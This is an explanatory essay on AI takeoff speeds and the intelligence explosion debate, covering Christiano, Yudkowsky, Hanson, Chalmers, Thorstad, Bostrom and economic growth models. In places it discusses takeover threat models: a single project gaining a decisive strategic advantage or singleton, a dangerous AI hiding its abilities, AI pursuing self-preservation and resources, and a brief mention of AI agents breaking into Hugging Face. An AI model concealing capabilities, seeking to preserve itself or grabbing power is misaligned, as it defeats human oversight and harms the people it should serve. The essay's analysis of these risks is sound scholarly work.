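The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in 2018. He defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. A four-year doubling, which means growth of about 19 per cent a year, would therefore give people some warning, though not much by the standards of ordinary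 politics. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

His main argument is that almost every impressive invention has a slightly worse but still useful predecessor. Before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it and already speeds things up.

When the two men argued about this in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that output would give much warning. He thought an AI might destroy the world before regulators allowed self-driving cars on the roads, because the AI would not need their approval. A dangerous AI might also hide its abilities. More fundamentally, he expected sudden jumps in ability. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

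Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it could easily have left a simple improvement unused. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would not leave such a large gain unused for long. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but neglects to set up a sales department, then sells millions as soon as it opens one.

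The reply weakens the chimpanzee example, though it doesn't establish how long the mediocre stage would last. Seven million of the roughly 500 million years since animals became common separate chimpanzees from humans. The same fraction of the history of AI research is about one year. A continuous process can still go from mediocre to overwhelming before a legislature has time to respond.

Christiano's definition also applies regardless of who produces the output. If one company's AIs ran every new factory and output doubled in four years and then in one, the takeoff would be slow by his definition, even though that company might end up owning most of the world. The takeoff would be fast, but with no single winner, if fifty companies released equally capable AIs in the same month and output doubled within a year without first doubling over four years. A slow takeoff does make a single winner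 less likely, because rivals can buy and study the mediocre AIs, though this again depends on how well improvements spread.

### Scoring the predictions of 2008

By 2023, some of the smaller predictions from the debate could be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses only the book of the debate, which runs from 2008 to 2013, to avoid judging either man on hand-picked remarks. It mostly includes claims that one of them made more than once and that events had since tested. For each claim, the reviewer asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

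| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

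Overall, Hanson probably did a little better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for him.

Hanson's position has held up best on sharing between AI systems. Most AI developers have settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Engineers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can even average the internal numbers of two image generators that share an architecture and training data, and get a working generator that mixes the two. Yudkowsky's apple example had suggested that this would be very hard.

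The record is just as clear on computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because running it on graphics chips let its creators make it much bigger. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000.

These results weaken the case for the brain in a basement, but they do less damage to the broader claim that one project could pull ahead. Even if two networks could exchange what they have learned, their owners may not let them, and a company can average its network with a rival's only if it has a copy of the rival's. The need for computing power may even favour a few rich firms, and Hanson himself listed unequal resources first among the things that widen the gap between competitors.

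The two questions about sharing also overlap, so together they should count for less than two separate questions. No score of this kind can test the main prediction, because only a case of an AI improving itself to superintelligence would show whether it did so alone.

### Later positions and where to draw the boundary

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that AI in the 2010s had become more capable and more general than he had argued to Hanson, and had done so earlier. He now distinguished two claims. The first was that developers might get large gains simply by training bigger systems for longer. The second, which he held more confidently, was that an AI near the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own code, would very probably be able to reach superintelligence.

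Hanson has changed less. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects that at some point in the next few centuries the economy will enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. In a podcast debate in 2024, he thought it quite possible that people would still do some jobs better than machines in 2100. Rapid progress in AI counts against that timetable, but his view of who gains does not depend on the timetable. He still argued that the spread of innovations has mattered more to growth than their invention, and that the world mostly grows together.

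Yudkowsky replied that a large enough AI would contain that whole process. A discovery in one part of it could reach every other part in less than a millisecond, with no need for books, trade or schools.

At this point the disagreement is partly about terminology. A million AI programs that specialise, compete for computing time and copy one another's discoveries would look to an economist like a small, fast economy. Yudkowsky could call them one agency if they pursued a common aim. As with Good's closely linked machines, whether they count as one or many depends on the definition, and measuring their speed would not settle it.

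Most of the dispute is over empirical questions. Researchers can measure how often one big insight outweighs a thousand small ones, how much computing power a capable AI needs and how quickly a rival can reproduce an improvement. They can also find out whether AI that is good at AI research speeds up progress or only maintains its pace as the problems get harder. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave different answers to these questions in 2008, and on some of them one man's answer has turned out to be closer to right.

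The measurements can also help in choosing the boundary. For judging who will pull ahead, it is natural to draw it where improvements stop spreading. Early humans' improvements did not spread to chimpanzees, so the boundary there was the species. Engelbart's ideas spread easily beyond his laboratory, so it makes little sense to treat his team as the thing that improved. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could pass messages to one another, but they all belonged to one developer. If such agents made discoveries in AI research and their developer kept those discoveries secret, the boundary would be the company, however many programs it contained.

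## Chalmers, Bostrom and the popular books

For most of the forty-five years after Good's paper, academics ignored his argument, and people discussed it on mailing lists, on blogs and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. The philosopher David Chalmers thought it deserved more academic attention, and in *The Singularity* (2010) he set it out as premises and a conclusion so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public and added an account of how one project might gain control of the world.

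Chalmers and Bostrom quote the same paragraph from Good. Chalmers describes a series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, while Bostrom mostly describes one system that improves.

### Chalmers's sequence of systems

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

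1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which was cautious by the standards of earlier authors. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

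The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers argued that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning procedure and run it for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a human brain in software isn't either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original.

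The third premise contains Good's argument. Chalmers used AI₁ for the first AI+ and AI₀ for its creator. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, and each system is significantly more intelligent than the one that made it. This series would lead to AI++ even if no machine in it ever became more intelligent than when it was built. Chalmers mentioned systems that improve themselves mainly as a way for the process to start below human level.

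The argument also doesn't limit how many machines there are at each stage. AI₁ might create a thousand equally intelligent successors, or five countries might each have their own line of machines. Chalmers needed only one unbroken line to conclude that AI++ will exist. He did not conclude that there would be only one AI++, or that the first would stay ahead.

The start of the sequence has the same gap as Good's paper, between a machine that outdoes any one person and a machine that outdoes the whole profession. In a more formal version of the argument, Chalmers wrote "Let AI₀ be us" and allowed AI₁ to be any AI+ more intelligent than its creator. If the creator is a whole research community, the first AI+ may not qualify as AI₁, and people might have to do much more work before the sequence could begin.

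Chalmers thought the most crucial assumption was what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He did not need it to hold forever. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, no machine will exceed the starting point by more than about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

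Chalmers gave a version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence, for readers who doubt that it is a single thing. This version requires an ability that amplifies itself, as programming might if better programmers can create still better ones. That ability must also be linked to others that people care about. He found such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy, though a very good designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself.

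Chalmers also separated intelligence from speed, then combined them by adding a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to each doubling of speed in Solomonoff's series. He pointed out that physics would stop this growth well before infinity, but doubted that human thinking was anywhere near those limits.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to go on. He accepted that a single AI+ that badly wanted to create a better one might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, if it were the first AI+. But if others already existed, he thought they might be able to control it and block the path to AI++.

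The number of machines therefore matters in a way that earlier authors had largely missed. Vinge thought competition would make the Singularity unavoidable, whereas in Chalmers's example many powerful systems stop one another. Which of them is right depends on whether the systems, or their owners, could agree on a limit and detect violations.

### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

Chalmers thought opponents would do best to deny the proportionality thesis. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on his article, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He was willing to grant that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he denied that there was good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing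 at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators; by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold. Thorstad argued that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers, so machines that took over the research would face it too. Even a small decline in returns would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

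Chalmers had defended proportionality with the example of Turing. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad answered that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He added that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. These are good objections, and the example is too slight to support a claim about dozens of generations.

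Chalmers had a better answer to diminishing returns, although he gave it before Thorstad wrote. He argued that even a small rise in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's own figures for chips suggest how this could work. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each one took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. Companies had to hire the extra researchers, because better chips did not supply them. But if AI systems did the research, each doubling of chip capacity would let about twice as many of them run on the same number of chips, when only about 14 per cent more would be needed.

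That is the strongest reply to the fishing argument, but some of the growing effort went into equipment, which additional AI researchers could not replace by thinking. The reply also departs from Chalmers's argument, because it relies on a growing population of researchers, who need not be more intelligent than their predecessors. Chalmers noted in passing that Solomonoff had discussed such a "population explosion" among AI researchers. Thorstad set aside economic claims of this sort as weaker than the one he was attacking, but thought they deserved serious consideration.

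Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks also allows a weaker kind of explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the other tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This rules out growth over many orders of magnitude by speed alone, but it would still allow ten years of research to be done in one.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom based his case on machine intelligence rather than on past economic growth, and he avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses. He expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as an equation:

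Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. If both double, progress continues at the same pace.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve the system. The "crossover" is the point beyond which the system itself supplies most of it. Until then, a project can speed up only by finding more people, money or computers. After the crossover, each improvement in the system adds to the effort available for the next one.

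*Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a guide to this part of the book for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's three speeds of takeoff from human level to superintelligence. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom could not rule out a slow takeoff but thought it less likely than the other two.

Which of these speeds the equation predicts depends on what one assumes about recalcitrance. Suppose engineers supply a constant amount of effort, the system supplies the same amount at the crossover, and the system's effort then grows in proportion to its ability. Suppose also that its ability is rising by 7.7 per cent a month at the crossover, and that only the assumption about recalcitrance varies.

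| Recalcitrance as ability doubles | Ability 18 months after the crossover | Ability ten years after the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Infinite | Not defined |
| Stays the same | 3 times the starting level | About 200 times |
| Doubles | About 2.1 times | About 7 times |

Bostrom illustrated an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance halves. By Thorstad's figures for that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If recalcitrance doubles instead, there is no explosion, even though the system has passed the crossover and does most of the work of improving itself.

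Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, based on the history of computing. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity had doubled every 18 months while the effort to improve it stayed roughly constant. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last, so at constant effort, each unit of capacity must become half as hard to add. Thorstad objected that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold increase in chip research shows, and concluded that recalcitrance had been rising.

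Whether the required effort rose depends on whether it is measured per doubling or per added unit of capacity. Suppose that in 1971 one unit of effort raised a chip's capacity from 1 to 2, and that by 2014 it took 18 units to go from about 3 million to about 6 million. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but the effort per added unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Bostrom's equation uses the second measure, so Thorstad's correction makes little difference to it. If chip capacity were the same thing as intelligence, the equation would still produce an explosion.

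The more damaging part of Thorstad's criticism is that growth in computing power is not the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles, recalcitrance has gone up.

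However, whether gains are "steady" depends on the scale. On the Elo scale that chess players use, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had warned that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Bostrom's equation helps show what people disagree about, but it cannot be used to calculate a speed until someone chooses and defends a unit of intelligence.

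Bostrom also described ways recalcitrance might suddenly drop. A new AI might read a large library that people had already written, or take over computers they had already built. *Superintelligence 6* argues that these would be one-off gains and had probably been used up already. It also argues that cheaper hardware would help any software project, and so gives no special reason to expect AI to speed up. The case for a fast takeoff then rests mainly on a huge increase in effort after the crossover.

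The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a generally favourable review of the book, Brundage (2015) reported that Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. He also quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI might run into a wall of complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains.

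### From the crossover to a singleton

The equation describes how fast one system improves. Bostrom's case for one system in control also requires that the leading project be far ahead of its rivals when it becomes powerful, and that it use its advantage.

A six-month lead could be more than enough for this or make little difference, depending on how fast ability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart and neither can copy the other. If ability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, so its system is 64 times as able as its rival's. If ability doubles every two years, the leader's system is only about 1.19 times as able. A slow takeoff would also leave time for a third project to start and for governments to notice.

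If growth accelerates, as in Bostrom's illustration, the gap in ability between two projects can widen even if the lead in time stays the same. Suppose engineers were doubling each system's ability every 18 months before the crossover. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 26 per cent ahead of a rival that is six months behind. Seventeen months later it is about eight times as able as the rival, and shortly after that the ratio grows without limit. An observer comparing the projects at the crossover might reasonably conclude that they were evenly matched.

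A large enough lead would give the project what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it achieve its aims worldwide, whatever they were, despite any opposition. He thought a project would probably use this advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

The crossover is harder for one project to reach than the equation suggests. An AI project gets most of what it uses from outside, including chips, published research and software. Suppose that 95 per cent of its progress comes from these sources and 5 per cent from its own staff. An AI that made the staff ten times as productive would speed the project up by nearly half, but the rest of the world would still be responsible for about two-thirds of its progress. The staff would have to become nineteen times as productive before the project reached the crossover.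 *Superintelligence 6* contains a similar criticism, that Bostrom does not show how one project could rival the whole world in producing what it needs. Hanson had made much the same complaint when he read the book.

Like Hanson's objection, this criticism is weaker if the project keeps its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. But the project's private share of progress has to become very large before anything like a factor of 64 is possible.

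To turn an advantage into a singleton, whoever holds the advantage must also decide to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take control of the world. One reason was its small arsenal, but its leaders also disagreed among themselves and had to consider voters, allies and their own consciences. A machine with a single aim might have none of these reasons to hold back. An obedient machine would leave the decision to its owners, who might have the same reasons for restraint as the American leaders.

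A singleton doesn't have to be a machine, either. A democratic world government would qualify if it could enforce its decisions, and so would a dictatorship. The term means only that a single agency has the final say, whether that agency is one AI, a million AIs or a parliament.

Bostrom was especially concerned about a singleton run by a machine because he thought a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Brundage's example is an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom also argued that certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly every goal. If one such system were in control, no equally powerful rival could correct a mistake in its goals, whereas if there were several, each might at least obstruct the others.

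Thorstad observed that the rest of this argument is harder to make without assuming rapid self-improvement. Bostrom accepted that slower progress gives other projects more time to compete, and less powerful machines would have more trouble taking over. Thorstad's objection does not rule out a singleton without an explosion, since people could create one by treaty or conquest.

### Collective superintelligence and several winners

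Bostrom thought AI was the most likely route to superintelligence, but he also considered copies of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and networks of people and machines. His list is close to Vinge's.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take. It might think as people do but much faster, its thinking might be better in quality, or it might be collective. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation or mind. Its members need not be more intelligent than people. He thought that if they became closely enough connected, the group might turn into a single unified mind.

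This form fits Bostrom's equation as well as any other, because optimization power is a total that can come from one system or a million. If an industry of AI systems worked on improving AI, the industry could pass the crossover even though no system in it did most of the work on itself. Bostrom's singular "system" is natural when he is discussing one project, but the equation doesn't require it.

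Whether anyone gets a decisive advantage would then depend on whether the members all work for one secretive company or are spread over fifty.

A later chapter deals with multipolar outcomes, in which several powerful agencies remain after superintelligence arrives. Bostrom thought these outcomes could be unpleasant. If firms could copy machine workers cheaply, wages might fall to the cost of running another copy, which could be far less than a person needs to live on. Owners of shares or land might become very rich, while people with only their labour to sell would depend on charity or the state. The machines might also multiply until most of them had barely enough resources to keep running.

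A multipolar world might not stay multipolar. The powers might agree to an enforceable treaty, or one of them might get ahead in a second technological transition. Bostrom suggested that groups of copies with a common goal could have an advantage in getting ahead. A human army or company has to spend effort to stop its members from deserting, stealing or working against one another. Copies that cared only about the group's goal could largely do without this effort, and a group of them might grow much larger than a human organisation could. Such a group would ordinarily be counted as many minds, but it would act politically as one power.

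Because of these chapters, Bostrom's overall position depends less on a single machine than his best-known scenario does. Brundage thought the book's advice on giving AI systems ethical aims would be useful even if no dominant superintelligence appeared. However, that advice mostly concerns the design of one system and is less useful for deciding how fifty companies should behave towards one another. Brundage also complained that the chapters on society contained few concrete proposals.

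### How later authors quote Good

Good taught in Virginia from 1967, and James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, went there to interview people who had known him. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an online excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat complained that people who quote Good's famous paragraph almost always leave out both the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it and the first sentence of the paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

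| Author | Is the docility condition in the quotation? | What gets more intelligent? | Is the line on human survival given with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | No | A series of systems, each of which creates the next | No |
| Barrat | Yes, after he first quotes the passage without it | "Machine or machines": one that improves itself, or a succession | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes | Usually one system that comes to improve itself | No |
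| Thorstad | No, the quotation stops a sentence earlier | Artificial agents that improve themselves | No |

Barrat was right about the line on survival, which none of the others quotes with the passage. His complaint about docility is only partly fair to later work, since Bostrom quoted the docility condition in full the following year. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) ends the quotation where Chalmers did, before the condition.

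An author who leaves out the condition has not necessarily overlooked the danger. Chalmers discussed at length how people might limit the abilities of AI systems or give them suitable values. Thorstad was testing whether machine intelligence would grow as fast as Good expected, which does not depend on the condition. The omission matters more when an author presents the last invention as a promise, because Good promised it only if people could keep the machine under control.

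Bostrom quoted Good, including the condition about docility, immediately before criticising the pioneers of AI for giving almost no thought to risk. Without the first sentence, the quotation makes Good look like an early exception who saw the danger. He did see it, and his condition suggests why hurrying might be a mistake. But the missing sentence shows that he also thought people needed the machine soon in order to survive.

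Some retellings change Good's argument as well as shorten it. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, credited him with the term but defined it as a chain of events that leads to AI systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Good had compared his machine with any one man. The newer comparison closes the gap between the individual and the profession, but it sets a much higher standard. People could build a machine that meets Good's definition many years before they build systems that meet this one.

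Barrat kept Good's ambiguity better than most when he wrote of a "machine or machines". Elsewhere, though, he suggested that Good arrived at the explosion by thinking of a machine that makes itself smarter and so becomes better at making itself smarter. In Good's papers, one machine usually designs another. Barrat also wrote that the intelligence explosion was "born" with the talks behind the 1965 paper, two years after IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960. Good had already described the explosion in his IBM lecture of December 1958.

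### Good's later change of mind

During his visit, Barrat asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, whether Good ever talked about the intelligence explosion. She remembered that he had changed his mind about it, and on Barrat's last day she found a biography that Good had written of himself in the third person. The IEEE Computer Society had asked him for it in 1998, when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thought Pendleton was probably the only other person who knew of it.

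In the biography Good recalled the first sentence of his 1965 paper, which he had written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He also thought that man would probably build the "deus ex machina" in his own image.

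Barrat called this a U-turn. Good had certainly changed what he recommended, since people have reason to hurry if they need the machine to survive and reason to wait if it may cause their extinction. But he had already mentioned extermination as a possible result in 1959, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the value of an ultraintelligent machine would be positive or negative. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good does not withdraw his claim that machines would design better machines.

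By 1998 Good had lost his hope that people could control how the machines arrived. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian oracles merging, but he now expected rivalry between countries to prevent anyone from stopping development. Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent the development of AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

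## Growth models in which the whole economy accelerates

Chalmers and Bostrom asked how intelligent a machine might become. Other authors, most of them economists, ask how fast research or output would grow if machines did more and more of the work. Their economy-wide account concerns the acceleration of total research or output, whoever produces it. The machines may never become cleverer than people, and who owns them usually doesn't affect the calculations.

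### Solomonoff's growing profession

The first of these models, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), covers a single profession. The paper lists milestones on the way to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving might take from one to fifty years. Machines that could read English and work on improving themselves might follow within five or ten years, and a machine with roughly human ability in several fields a few years later.

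He then argued that training the first such machine would cost a great deal, but that its owners could copy its memory to the next one very cheaply. In about ten years there could be ten thousand copies, enough to match the few thousand people who were then advancing computer science.

The series of ever shorter doublings that Ord and Chalmers credit to Solomonoff is a simplification. The paper itself has two equations and a budget:

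dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733·c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys enough machines to match the whole human research community.

The first equation makes the community grow by whatever the budget buys. The second makes the percentage growth of computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. The constant 0.1733 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 4, so a community of the original size doubles the power per dollar every four years, as Solomonoff thought it was doing in 1985. A community twice as large does it in two. Together the equations give:

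dc/dt = R + 0.0866·(c² − 1)

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget R. This takes roughly 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. The budget matters mostly at the start, because cheaper computing drives most of the later growth.

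Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost a thousandth of that forty years later. Hardware equal to ten thousand brains would then cost $100 million, and spending $10 million a year would make R equal to 0.1. On these figures, the process starts around 2025 and reaches infinity around 2036. The community takes about five years to double, and it reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point.

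He didn't expect an infinite number of researchers. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely. He saw the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. So far this had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

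In this model computing gets cheaper for every buyer, so the ten thousand machines could belong to one ministry or to a hundred universities. But Solomonoff added an argument for a single large machine. He thought "two experts in the same head" were better than two in the same room, because the parts of one machine could share all their information, while human scientists have to talk. Multiplying a machine's capacity by ten would then multiply its scientific output by much more than ten. If he was right, owners of separate machines would have a strong reason to combine them.

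### Hanson's economy of machine workers

Hanson (1998) modelled the world economy rather than a single profession. He announced the paper to the Extropians' mailing list as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and later retitled it *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It treats machine intelligence as a cheaper kind of labour. Computers slowly get cheaper and employers use them for one job after another, with no single date on which machine intelligence is invented.

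At first computers make human labour more valuable. A shop with a good stock-control system gets more work out of each assistant, so wages rise as computers improve. Once computers are cheap enough to replace the assistants themselves, wages have to fall as the price of computers falls.

Hanson chose numbers that he considered conservative. Population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Computers start with a weight of 2 per cent in production, and labour with 25 per cent. With these numbers, world output grows by a familiar 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years.

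When machines can do the work of people, labour's weight of 25 per cent is added to the computers' 2 per cent, so the input that is quickly getting cheaper has a total weight of 27 per cent. Growth rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If all the weights are a fifth higher, output doubles in less than six months.

In Hanson's model, growth jumps from one steady rate to another and stays there, because he fixed the rate of technical progress in advance. He called the result an "intelligence population explosion" because the machines multiply, though Yudkowsky pointed out that they never become more intelligent.

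The model is much more informative about who gets the money. For example, two people might each have an income of $40,000 when machines become cheap enough to replace workers. One lives on wages, which halve every two years along with the price of computers. The other owns a fixed share of the world's capital. After ten years, the first earns $1,250 a year and the second receives about $3.6 million. Average income per person in this booming economy would not show the difference.

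A small change in tastes could reverse the fall in wages. Hanson supposed that customers might insist on a human for some services, perhaps for status. If these jobs kept a weight of 5 per cent in production, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and in the long run wages would double nearly as often.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves as the economy's cumulative output grows. In this version, a fall in labour's weight from 0.25 to just 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady rate, and growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive to the third decimal place of labour's weight can show that an explosion is possible, but it can hardly predict one. Hanson kept to the conservative version.

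He cited one check from outside the model, his own projection of past trends in world growth. Its median prediction, with large uncertainty, was that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025. This has not happened.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil made his forecasts by extrapolating past trends. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argued that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so the pace of progress keeps rising. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

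Such a figure follows if the pace of progress doubles every decade and each decade counts at its closing pace. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of about 20,000. A pace that doubles every ten years grows by a constant 7 per cent a year, so it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil argued that the growth rate was itself rising. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the Singularity at 2045.

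The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguished two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They placed Kurzweil in the first group and said Vinge appeared to belong in the second, though Vinge had written in 1998 that he never meant anything infinite.

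### The growth equation

Much of this literature uses some form of one equation:

dA/dt = g·A^(1+β)

A is the level of whatever is growing, such as technology, and starts at 1. Its growth rate is g·A^β, where g is the initial rate, say 5 per cent a year, and β determines whether progress makes further progress easier or harder.

| β | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | A after 30 years | A after 39 years |
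|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16.6 years | 23.4 years | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 years | 8.3 years | 16 | 1,600 |

When β is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 14 years. When β is below 0, growth continues at a falling rate, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into 40 years. The 40-year figure comes from the solution of the equation, A = (1 − βgt)^(−1/β). The bracket reaches zero when t = 1/(βg) = 1/(0.5 × 0.05) = 40.

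Before such a model reaches infinity, something the equation leaves out must start to limit growth. In the last row of the table, A passes 200 million one day before the end, so all the remaining growth would have to happen in hours. Long before then, the time needed to build factories and power stations or run experiments would slow growth. The equation may still be useful for the first 30 years, in which A rises sixteenfold.

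Growth can also accelerate very slowly when β is positive. If β were 0.01, A would reach infinity after 2,000 years. After 100 years, it would be about 169, compared with 148 under plain exponential growth, and a statistician with real, noisy data could probably not distinguish the two. An argument about AI therefore has to show that β would be large once machines did the research.

Aghion and colleagues derived two kinds of accelerating growth from ordinary growth theory. If machines do every task in making goods, and ideas keep improving at a steady rate, growth accelerates but output remains finite at every date. If machines also do every task in producing ideas, output can become infinite at a finite date, because more machines produce more ideas and more ideas allow the economy to build more machines. This second outcome occurs only if past ideas make new ones easier to find.

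### Bottlenecks

Bottlenecks, which Thorstad's argument also relied on, limit a process to a tenfold speedup if a tenth of the work can be neither replaced nor sped up. A research project with this bottleneck that now takes a hundred days would still take ten, even if AI did the rest instantly. Most of the gain comes early, since an AI that did the rest a hundred times as fast would already bring the project down to 10.9 days.

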